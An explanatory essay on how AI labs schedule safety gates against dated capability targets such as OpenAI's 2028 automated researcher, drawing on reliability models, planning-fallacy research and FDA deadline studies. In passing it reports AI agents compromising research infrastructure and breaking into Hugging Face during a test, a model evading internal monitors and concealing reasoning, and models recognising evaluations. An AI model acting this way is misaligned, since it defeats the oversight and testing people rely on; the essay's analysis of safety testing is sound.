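# Scheduling safety gates against dated capability targets in AI labs

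## Capability dates and safety gates in an AI lab

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its own safety rules require it to halt development of any model that can fully automate AI research until it has specified safeguards strong enough for such a model. It has set no date for those safeguards.

A dated capability target is a lab's stated aim to have a system with a given ability by a named date, which guides how the lab assigns staff and computing power. The halting rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets up a safety gate, a point in development that a model may not pass until stated safety conditions hold. Until recently, targets and gates seldom conflicted. The framework dates from a time when OpenAI could still rely on its models being too weak to do severe harm in fields such as biology or hacking, even without safeguards. By September 2026, the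 tension between targets and gates was public. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in one weekend the company published evidence that AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning about the dangers of that acceleration and asked AI companies to slow down.

### Where a gate can stand in a model's life

A lab first pretrains a large language model by having a neural network predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and correcting the network's weights, its internal numbers. The lab can schedule a safety gate before this run starts or partway through it, at a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights that testers can examine. OpenAI's framework provides for testing at a checkpoint when the company's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release.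 Some safety work can be done only at this stage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for what was then OpenAI's most capable released model, lists the composition of the pretraining data among the things the company changed to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. A lab that thinks of a better data mix after the run ends must mostly save it for the next model.

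In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the lab sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Many of these tasks involve running code and using tools, so a model can do damage while it is still in training. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service its training depended on. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a gate within this stage. The company had put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

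Then the lab's own staff start using the model, often before any customer does. This internal deployment is the stage that matters most for a target like OpenAI's, because an automated AI researcher works inside the lab. The company could reach its 2028 goal without releasing anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work. A lab with a safety gate only at release would not have checked any of this internal use in advance.

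OpenAI has enforced safety gates on internal deployment. In July 2026, after incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment and rebuilt the safety system around it. For Astra, the company added alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted deployment for a period before opening the model to researchers more broadly as a coding agent.

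Release to customers is the most familiar gate, but a released model may need another safety assessment. OpenAI's framework requires one if the company later publishes the model's weights or lets customers retrain it, because the earlier safety findings may no longer apply.

### Targets, forecasts, release dates and commitments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Pachocki announced in an October 2025 livestream that the company aims to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

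OpenAI now defines the intern fairly clearly, as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that it met this goal on time. The 2028 researcher is less clearly defined. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quoted the phrase "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, Pachocki had in mind a tool that goes from hypothesis to experiment to write-up with limited human supervision. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing a researcher that can work under human supervision, without saying that the supervision would be limited. These may all describe one system, or the aim may have softened,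 and none of the descriptions includes a test that would show which is true.

The vagueness matters because the Preparedness Framework's halting rule applies when a model reaches the "Critical" level of self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it can bring about a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks. A supervised model with the skill of an ordinary human researcher would not meet the first condition, but enough copies of it, running on the hundreds of thousands of chips that Altman has in mind for the project, might meet the second. So OpenAI could conceivably reach its target without triggering the halt, but it would be unwise to plan on that.

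Altman hedged both dates, calling them "plausible" and allowing that the company might "totally fail", but OpenAI still treats them as targets. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reported that Altman described them as the "core thrust of our research program". Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026) reported that the company had made the automated researcher its "North Star" and was pulling together its work on reasoning models, agents and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In the same livestream, Pachocki presented safety plans in five layers, ranging from the model's values to the security of the whole system. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* gives no dates for these layers, although it does for the capabilities.

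A forecast can be worded like a target. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls it plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. Anthropic treats this as a date to be ready by, and it lists dated safety goals, most of which it expects to have reached by then. If early 2027 passes without such a system, Anthropic will not have missed a deadline. But the difference between a forecast and a target is smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic is building the systems it predicts, and a forecast that managers repeat often enough can start to work like a target.

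A release date applies to one product, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026. A lab that is running late can sometimes meet a release date by shipping a smaller model or switching features off. These measures don't help it meet a capability target, which requires a particular ability.

A commitment is a promise about the lab's own conduct, which the lab can keep whatever its models can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. Other commitments depend on an event. For example, if Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automated research than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. OpenAI's pledge to slow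 or stop work on systems that it cannot adequately safeguard is also a commitment, but it has a condition instead of a date.

### What a safety framework can demand

The gates mostly come from frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). In such a framework, a lab publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of each counts as a threshold, and which safeguards it requires at that threshold to lower the risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic has since loosened this commitment. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it declines to follow the industry-wide list alone. It argues that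 if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

These documents began as voluntary policies, and lawmakers later built on them. GovAI traces their influence on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian law and the European code of practice, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

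That framework tracks model capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each. A model that reaches High needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

For self-improvement, a model reaches the High threshold when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The only safeguard listed at that level is security. But OpenAI says it has the threshold because the safety research, operations and security needed at Critical are large investments, and the company must be well along with them by the time it reaches High. This reasoning is based on lead time,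 the time between starting work on a safeguard and having it in use.

It is hard to estimate the lead time for safeguards that nobody has specified. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the 2025 version left the safeguards for Critical models open. OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, 2026, that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

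Between them, the two companies' frameworks can demand five kinds of prerequisite:

- dangerous-capability tests, which measure what a model could do in the hands of a determined attacker;
- misuse safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, and limits on who gets access;
- security, which protects the weights from theft and confines what the model itself can reach;
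- alignment evidence, which bears on whether the model would cause harm unprompted;
- monitoring of what the model does in use, with people who can stop it.

### Which prerequisites have to wait for the model

Alignment evidence depends most heavily on the finished model, because it concerns how a particular set of weights behaves. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it could not have learned before Astra existed. Some tests also arrive late. After the July incidents, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed, reasoning that a test should resemble the long tasks a model meets in real use. Smaller training runs can give early but indirect evidence about the finished model, which is why OpenAI used them while the largest run was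 on hold.

Dangerous-capability tests also need the finished model for their final result. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, run at the highest settings with the best available supporting software. This may require preparing a separate variant. Even then, OpenAI treats the score as a lower bound on what people might get out of the model later. Slower follow-up work can include laboratory studies and probing by human experts. Before the model is finished, testers can write the questions, build the software, set the score that will count as a warning, and rehearse the whole process on checkpoints.

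Security is nearly the reverse. A lab can encrypt checkpoints, isolate networks and remove unneeded access privileges long before a new model exists, and it should, because this work is slow. When OpenAI hardened its research environments, the work took substantial engineering and delayed its frontier research. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the same period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolation soon.

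Some of the work on misuse safeguards and monitoring carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards across deployments, so that most releases need few new ones. Its framework has staff start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, the automated investigators carry over, as does the rule that staff pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The detectors that read a model's internal activity presumably need refitting for each new model. Monitoring takes both time and computing power, and OpenAI put the computing overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computation that it monitors.

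A monitor that worked on the last model may also do worse on the next. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could evade internal monitors on some sabotage tasks when testers asked it to try. So even a monitor built well ahead of time needs a final test on the model it will watch.

A lab that treats all of this as "safety" work and starts it only when the model is ready therefore wastes months in which it could have built most of the security and much of the monitoring. That work then falls in the testing window, the time between when a model is ready to test and when it is due, and competes with the checks that could not have been done earlier. A lab with a target date like March 2028 needs to decide in what order to schedule these prerequisites and what rule determines whether a model may move on, so that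 if something runs late, the lab postpones the date rather than cutting the checks.

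## Why a fixed end date shortens safety testing

The testing window runs from the day a model is ready to test to the day it is due. If the lab refuses to move the due date, each day that training runs late removes a day of testing.

Suppose a model is due on day 180 and the lab plans to finish training it on day 120, which leaves 60 days for testing. If training runs 25 percent over, it ends on day 150 and testers have 30 days, half of what they expected. Because training was planned to take twice as long as testing, each 1 percent overrun in training removes 2 percent of the testing time. A 50 percent overrun would leave no time for testing. If the lab had planned 160 days of training and only 20 of testing, a 12.5 percent overrun would have been enough to leave none.

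Managers can also shorten the testing window by moving D earlier. TechBriefly's *openai speeds ai testing sparks safety concerns* (2025) described eight testers, inside and outside OpenAI, who had "just days" for evaluations that they said normally take several months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which drew on the same Financial Times story, cited sources who attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. More than a year later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported the same complaint from testers, some of whom had days instead of the weeks they used to get.

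### How much a shorter window misses

Software engineers can estimate how many problems testers miss by stopping early with the simple Goel-Okumoto model, which assumes that testers find problems at a rate proportional to the number they haven't found yet. If m is the number found by time t, then dm/dt = b(a − m), where a is the number they would find if they tested forever and b is how readily they find each one. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) solves this equation, starting from no problems found, to get m = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

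Suppose a typical problem takes 30 days of testing to turn up, so b is 1/30 per day. (The 30 days is an illustration, not a measurement from an AI lab.) The share of findable problems that testers have found after t days is 1 − e^(−t/30), which is 86 percent after 60 days, 63 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 10.

Halving the testing window from 60 days to 30 nearly triples the number of findable problems that testers miss, from 14 in every 100 to 37. A manager who wants to ship may still find the cut reasonable, because the first 30 days bring in 63 percent of the problems and the next 30 only another 23 percent. Each further day cut leaves more problems unfound than the last, because the rate of discovery falls from more than two problems a day at day 10 to about one every two days at day 60.

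The 2015 paper uses the curve to choose the release time that minimizes the combined cost of testing before release and fixing failures under warranty afterwards. Roughly, a company should stop when another day of testing costs more than it saves. With a fixed D, the lab stops on that date, however fast testers are still finding problems. The paper's method also needs a monetary cost for each missed problem. A software company can get this from its warranty costs, but I know of no comparable figures for a model that helps someone build a weapon.

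 The exponential curve may also be too kind to short windows. It starts at full speed, as if testers were productive from the first morning. *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) gives an S-shaped alternative, 1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt), for cases in which reports arrive late or one fault masks another. With the same b, the two curves compare as follows:

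| Testing window | Share found, exponential curve | Share found, S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 86% | 59% |
| 30 days | 63% | 26% |
| 10 days | 28% | 4% |

On the S-shaped curve, cutting the testing window from 60 days to 30 loses more than half of the findings. AI testing plausibly starts slowly too, because testers have to learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model. According to TechBriefly's sources, OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, and they discovered concerning capabilities only after two months. This is a single case from unnamed people, but a 60-day window would have closed at about the time testers began to find those capabilities.

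### Rare and hidden problems

Both curves depend on assumptions that suit ordinary bugs better than dangerous ones. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the Goel-Okumoto model assumes that every fault has the same constant chance of turning up and that repair is instant and perfect.

Software faults differ widely in how often they cause failures. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reprints data from a program whose testers removed bugs one at a time. The first bug listed had a 98 percent chance of causing a failure on each input, and the sixth had less than a 0.1 percent chance. Testers find the common faults first, so the remaining faults are rarer than those already found.

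Suppose one of the model's problems is a hundred times harder to find than the typical one, and takes 3,000 days of testing to find on average. Testers have a 2 percent chance of finding it in 60 days and a 1 percent chance in 30. The chance is poor either way, and an extra month would barely improve it. For problems this hard to find, a lab has to rely mostly on safeguards that still work when testers have missed something, such as monitoring and limits on what the model can access.

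A deliberately hidden problem is worse still, because extra days of the same testing won't expose it if the model recognizes the test and behaves well throughout. The total, a, excludes such a problem because it counts only the faults that testers would eventually discover. Testers could therefore correctly report that they had found 86 percent of the findable problems without having learned anything about this one. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning when someone is evaluating them.

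Time in these formulas means testing effort, which a lab can sometimes buy. Butler and Finelli calculated that showing a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, but 114 years with 10,000 copies. AI models are far easier to copy than aircraft computers, so a lab could run a month of automated tests in a few days if it gave testers enough computing power. But many outside testers told Axios that they often share a single access point and soon hit its usage caps. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is acceptable, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

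### Repairs need a share of the window

Testing makes a model safer only if somebody acts on the results. A plan that schedules testing right up to the end date leaves no time to fix the problems testers find or to check that the fixes worked.

Suppose that in the example repairs take 15 days and retesting takes 10. The original 60-day window leaves 35 days for first-round testing, in which testers find 69 percent of the findable problems on the exponential curve. If training runs over and the window shrinks to 30 days, only five days remain for the first round, and the share falls to 15 percent. The team could test for longer, but it would have no time to repair the problems it found, which would make a waiver more attractive.

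A repair can also fail or cause a new fault. Retraining a model to refuse one kind of request may change how it handles others, so the retest has to cover more than the original problem. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, part of a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, lists rework as a separate risk. In its example plan for building a house, rework has a 25 percent chance of being needed and can lengthen the affected work by up to 35 percent. With this and the other risks included, the house has less than a 1 percent chance of being finished on the planned date of February 10. To be 70 percent sure, the owner would have to plan for April 14.

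Testing can cause delays. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an outside AI company, during a safety test. A plan should include time for dealing with unexpected events like this one.

### Why testing absorbs the delay

GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines a project's critical path as the longest chain of dependent activities, which determines the earliest possible finish. Slack, or total float, is how long an activity can slip before it delays that finish.

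In the example, 120 days of training followed by 60 days of testing make a chain of 180 days with no slack. Suppose the lab is also hardening its networks, work that starts on the first day, takes 100 days and has to be finished by release. That work has 80 days of slack. If training slips by 30 days, the longest chain grows to 210 days, and speeding up the network team would not shorten it. The lab must move the release date, accept a less capable model or cut the testing.

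When the end date is fixed, testing is the easiest work to cut. A lab that stops training early has a weaker model and may visibly miss its capability target. If it stops testing early, it still has a test report, and the report lists fewer problems. A reader can't easily tell whether that is because the model is good or because the testing was short. Brooks (1975) described the same temptation in *The Mythical Man-Month*, an essay on why software projects run late. A manager who is behind can reschedule, formally reduce the task, or watch the team silently reduce it through "hasty design and incomplete testing".

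Testers aren't always in a position to object to short testing windows. Chan told Axios that outside evaluators rely on companies to give them access voluntarily, so they "have to stay on their good side", and he said this dependence leads to the short windows.

Managers also tend to learn that they need more time late in a project, when a delay is most expensive. In the projects that Brooks examined, few managers had planned to spend half of the schedule on testing, but most ended up doing so. Many of the projects were on time until system testing, when the team tests all the parts together. By then the project is fully staffed, each day costs the most, and other parts of the business are waiting for the product. An AI lab in this position has customers expecting a model and computing power set aside to run it.

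### Five teams and one gate

A safety gate usually depends on work from several teams. If a separate team handles each of the five kinds of prerequisite in the frameworks, each team has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, and their delays are independent, then the chance that all five finish on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. To raise that chance to 80 percent, each team would need about a 96 percent chance of finishing on time.

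Five team leaders can each report, accurately, that they will probably be ready on time, and a gate that depends on all five will still probably open late. Schedulers call this merge bias. It is easy to miss because nobody has done anything wrong. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging tasks and was already five days behind. The program's management review had identified one risk, and nobody had run a schedule risk analysis because the contract didn't require one.

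The figure of 33 percent assumes that the five teams' delays are independent, so it is too pessimistic if the delays have common causes. Druker (2010), in *JCL in a Nutshell*, gives the example of two friends driving to a restaurant, each with an even chance of being on time. Both arrive on time in 25 percent of cases if their journeys are independent, 33 percent if traffic and weather affect them both and their travel times have a correlation of 0.5, and 50 percent if they share a car. Druker suggests a correlation of about 0.5 for different people working on the same component, which seems a fair description of five safety teams working on one AI model. With that correlation and the same kind of bell-curve assumption, five teams with an 80 percent chance each would all be on time in about 51 percent of cases. With perfect correlation, the figure would be 80 percent.

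But correlation also makes the bad cases worse. When GAO added strong correlation between related trades to its house-building example, the middle estimate of the finish date hardly moved, but the date with an 80 percent chance of being met slipped by a working week. Tasks tend to run long together when they share a cause of delay. In an AI lab the obvious shared cause is a late model, because every team that needs the finished weights loses the same 30 days. The lab might otherwise move people from a team that is ahead to one that is behind, but after a late training run there may be no team ahead.

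### Why the lab doesn't catch up

A lab could protect itself by planning for an overrun, but people are bad at this even when they have seen many overruns. They tend to believe their own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late, which is called the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honors theses. On average, those who finished had predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. When the researchers asked for a date that assumed everything went "as poorly as it possibly could", the average prediction was 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met it.

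The students took 64 percent longer than they predicted. With an overrun that large, the due date for the model in the example would have passed before testing began. Students writing theses are only loosely comparable to a lab with professional planners and records of past training runs, but the reasons for their mistake may apply more closely. In another of the experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Seventy-one percent of their thoughts were about plans for the work and its likely progress, 7 percent were about past experience, and 3 percent were about possible obstacles. When the researchers had students connect their past experience with the current prediction, the predictions were no longer too optimistic. Outside observers tended to overestimate how long other people would take.

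Working in a team doesn't cure over-optimistic estimates. In a 2005 experiment by Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, reported in *The Psychologist*, people who made their estimates in a group thought more positively, dwelling on their own skill or their team-mates' ability. The researchers suggested combining individual forecasts instead. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* cites experimental evidence that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the fallacy, while paying them to finish fast makes it worse. A lab that rewards its staff for hitting a capability date should therefore expect optimistic estimates of when the model will be ready and how long the testers will have.

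Brooks's law holds that adding people, the natural response to a visible delay, makes a late software project later. Brooks called the law an outrageous oversimplification and illustrated it with an example. Three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, with a milestone at the end of each month, and they take two months to reach the first milestone. If only the work for that milestone was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go. Finishing on time would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two to the original three.

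One of the three experienced workers must spend the third month training the newcomers. Only the other two make progress that month, which leaves seven person-months of work for five people to do in one month. They will miss the date, as they would have without the newcomers. The actual situation is worse because the manager also has to divide the work again among five people and allow for more testing at the end. Growing the team from three people to five also raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from three to ten.

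Brooks's law applies unevenly to safety testing. Running a fixed set of automated tests on more machines is like Brooks's example of reaping wheat, where doubling the workers halves the time. Probing a model by hand, working out why it misbehaved and repairing it are closer to debugging, in which each step depends on the last. A chemist or security expert who joins in the final two weeks has to learn how the model behaves from the same few people who are trying to finish the tests. The lab could avoid some of this by training extra testers before the model is ready, but only if it expected the delay.

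### Parkinson's objection

A good argument for fixed dates is that a lab that waited for its testers to run out of ideas might never release anything. Parkinson (1955) observed in *Parkinson's Law* that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". Testing is especially prone to this because the detection curve never reaches 100 percent and a conscientious tester can always think of one more thing to try.

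Buehler and colleagues found some support for the objection. In their second study, students whose academic projects had external deadlines predicted they would finish in 5.9 days on average but took 11.0. The work was due in 12.9 days on average, and 80.6 percent met the deadline. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions correlated only weakly (0.23). The thesis students had no external deadline, and four of the 37 still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later.

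That close relationship may exist partly because teachers allow more time for bigger assignments. The study also recorded when students finished but not how good their work was, which is what matters most for a safety gate. Researchers have since measured how deadlines affect quality in software, drug approval and spaceflight.

Parkinson's objection is strongest when the work has a definite end and people would otherwise waste some of their time. Labs should therefore set deadlines for preparing test questions, building the testing software and encrypting checkpoints. They should also set one for completing a list of required tests, provided the team can't meet it by dropping tests. The objection is much weaker for an open-ended search that is still turning up problems, because testers would use extra time to find more. On the exponential curve, testers who stop at day 30 are still finding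 more than one new problem a day for every 100 present at the start.

Even for the open-ended search, the lab can give testers 60 days from the day the model is ready instead of making D their deadline. They would still have an equally firm date to work to, and a late training run couldn't shorten their testing time.

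## What studies of deadlines found in software, drug approval and spaceflight

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers, and most of the high-quality studies among them reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. The productivity finding gives some support to Parkinson's law, but it contradicts most of the models that companies use to estimate costs, in which shortening a schedule increases the total hours of work. Kuutila and colleagues traced time pressure mainly to errors in those estimates, and noted that its effects most often came to light in quality assurance, when a team checks its software.

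Trading care for speed helps a lab less in safety testing than in other work, because a tester who reads twice as many of a model's answers a day, but less carefully, may find fewer problems.

### Hidden shortcuts in software

Managers can easily tell when work is late, but often can't tell when it is poor. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) mathematically models developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. A developer who can't finish properly in time can either admit it or take a shortcut that may not be discovered until later. Managers often try to prevent shortcuts by adding slack to their best estimate of the time needed, but Austin showed that this doesn't always work. As the title of INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) suggests, he also found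 that very tight deadlines can improve quality.

On the blog *The Shape of Code*, Jones describes the model as a game between two developers, each of whom may face an impossible deadline. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a developer who asks for more time loses 10 points of reputation if the other finishes on time, and none if the other also asks. A developer who takes a shortcut loses 4 points on average, because somebody may discover it later.

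If the other developer is honest and 20 percent of deadlines are impossible, a developer who asks for more time loses 8 points on average, so one who can't finish will take the shortcut. If 80 percent are impossible, a developer who asks loses only 2 points on average, because the other developer will probably have to ask as well. Once more than 60 percent are impossible, a developer who can't finish loses fewer points by asking for more time than by taking the shortcut.

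Slack makes impossible deadlines rarer, so it reduces the number of shortcuts. But a developer who still can't finish is then probably the only one, and has more reason to hide it. Under very tight deadlines, the game has two stable outcomes, one where both developers ask for more time and one where both cheat. Cheating is stable because if the other developer always takes shortcuts, and so always seems to finish on time, a developer who asks for more time loses the full 10 points however tight the deadlines are.

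A lab would do better to make it easy to ask for more time than to make every deadline impossible. When a model arrives 30 days late, all the safety teams run short of time at once, and in Austin's model that should make it easier for each team to admit it. A manager can undo this effect by asking the team leaders one at a time, because each may then assume the others are on track.

Austin's result comes from reasoning about incentives, and data from real projects are less clear-cut. In *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time*, Nan and Harter (2009) used project data from a large technology company to test for a U-shaped effect, in which moderate pressure makes a project shorter and cheaper but too much makes it longer and more expensive again. They found this effect for budget pressure but not for schedule pressure.

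An earlier conference paper, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003), found a U shape for time pressure and no significant effect of time pressure on quality. These results call for caution about the theory that moderate pressure is beneficial, since the effect seems to depend on how researchers measure pressure. The quality finding is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the company's developers held their standards or that some of their shortcuts hadn't yet come to light.

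*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) described a slower kind of damage, based on case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. A manager who is behind can push people to work harder or give them time to improve the process. Pushing harder brings results at once, partly because people stop spending time on maintenance and improvement. Neglecting that work does harm later, when more things go wrong and fixing them takes up time that could have gone into prevention.

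A lab could fall into this trap by moving engineers from building the monitoring system for its next model to urgent repairs on the current one. It might meet the current date but reach the next safety gate with less of its monitoring built and even more repairs to do.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The closest thing to a natural experiment on safety deadlines comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Before 1992 it had no time limits on its reviews, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then let it collect fees from drug companies in exchange for faster decisions. The FDA had six months from submission to review a priority drug and 12 months to review a standard one, which Congress shortened to 10 months in 1997. It had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of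 dollars in fees.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once review deadlines were in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines, the approval rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months and in the tenth when it was 10. The peak moved with the deadline, which wouldn't be explained by hard cases naturally taking about a year.

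It is harder to show that the deadlines also made the decisions worse. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, checking whether each later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, or was completely withdrawn from the market. The paper first reported one of these problems in 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others.

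The FDA then pointed out errors in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself. His corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a later problem in the two groups, is about 3.4. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.5 to 7.9, so the deadline might be associated with a modest increase in risk or a very large one. With so few cases, a dispute over four or five warnings could noticeably change the estimate.

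In the 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the comparison on 337 drugs, this time adjusting for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience with the FDA. The odds ratio was 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the analysis still contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting both, they found the link between time limits and safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist and Carpenter was defending his own finding, so both sides had a stake in the result.

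A later study in the medical journal JAMA, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), covered 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.90 times the others' rate of later safety events, with a 95 percent interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This is smaller than Carpenter's estimates, perhaps partly because the study counted a wider range of events, which affected 32 percent of the products. Somewhat less than double seems a fairer single estimate of the deadline effect than triple or no effect.

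The deadline may not account for all of the extra harm, though. In the same study, products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, so fast reviews were evidently not dangerous in themselves. Straightforward applications probably go through quickly, leaving the difficult ones to pile up at the deadline, in which case some of the extra harm would come from the drugs rather than the rush. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by matching near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time in review before the deadlines existed, and they report that the result held up.

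Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, reviewers settle its dose, its warnings and the plan for managing its risks, often near the end of the review. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that this late work suffers most when a deadline is close. An AI lab similarly decides at the end of testing who gets access to a model, which requests to block and what to monitor. A rushed lab could get these conditions wrong even if the model was fit for release.

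Carpenter and colleagues also explain why an agency might risk a bad approval to meet a deadline. A missed deadline is immediately visible and brings a quick and certain budget cut, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and hard to measure, and may take years to appear.

#### Deadlines that nobody imposed

Deadlines that AI labs choose for themselves may create as much pressure to rush as the FDA's, which Congress imposed with a penalty attached. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.64 percent of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for the other months. As far as the researchers knew, none of these regulators was formally judged on its year-end output. The FDA even reports its approvals by a fiscal year that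 ends in September.

Drug approvals also rose before holidays, but only in countries that celebrated them. They surged in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries before Lunar New Year. The researchers concluded that regulators like to finish pending work before a holiday.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year, although the American estimate was only marginally significant. The difference was larger in years when regulators made a larger share of their approvals in December. The December drugs were no more novel than the others, and in the American data the effect remained after adjusting for how widely patients used the drugs.

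One of the researchers' checks doesn't quite fit their explanation. They worked out which American drugs had a formal deadline in December and found no extra adverse effects among them. They take this as evidence that companies weren't timing risky applications to arrive in a busy month. But drugs due in December should also be more likely than others to be reviewed in a December rush, so one would expect at least a small increase in adverse effects.

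Cohen and colleagues also point out that extra adverse effects don't prove that a rushed approval was a mistake, because patients may have gained from getting the drug sooner. Even so, an agency that is too cautious should loosen its standards all year round, not only before Christmas. One of their suggestions is a "holding tank", in which the regulator would re-examine the drugs it had approved in the rush in early January, before any went on sale.

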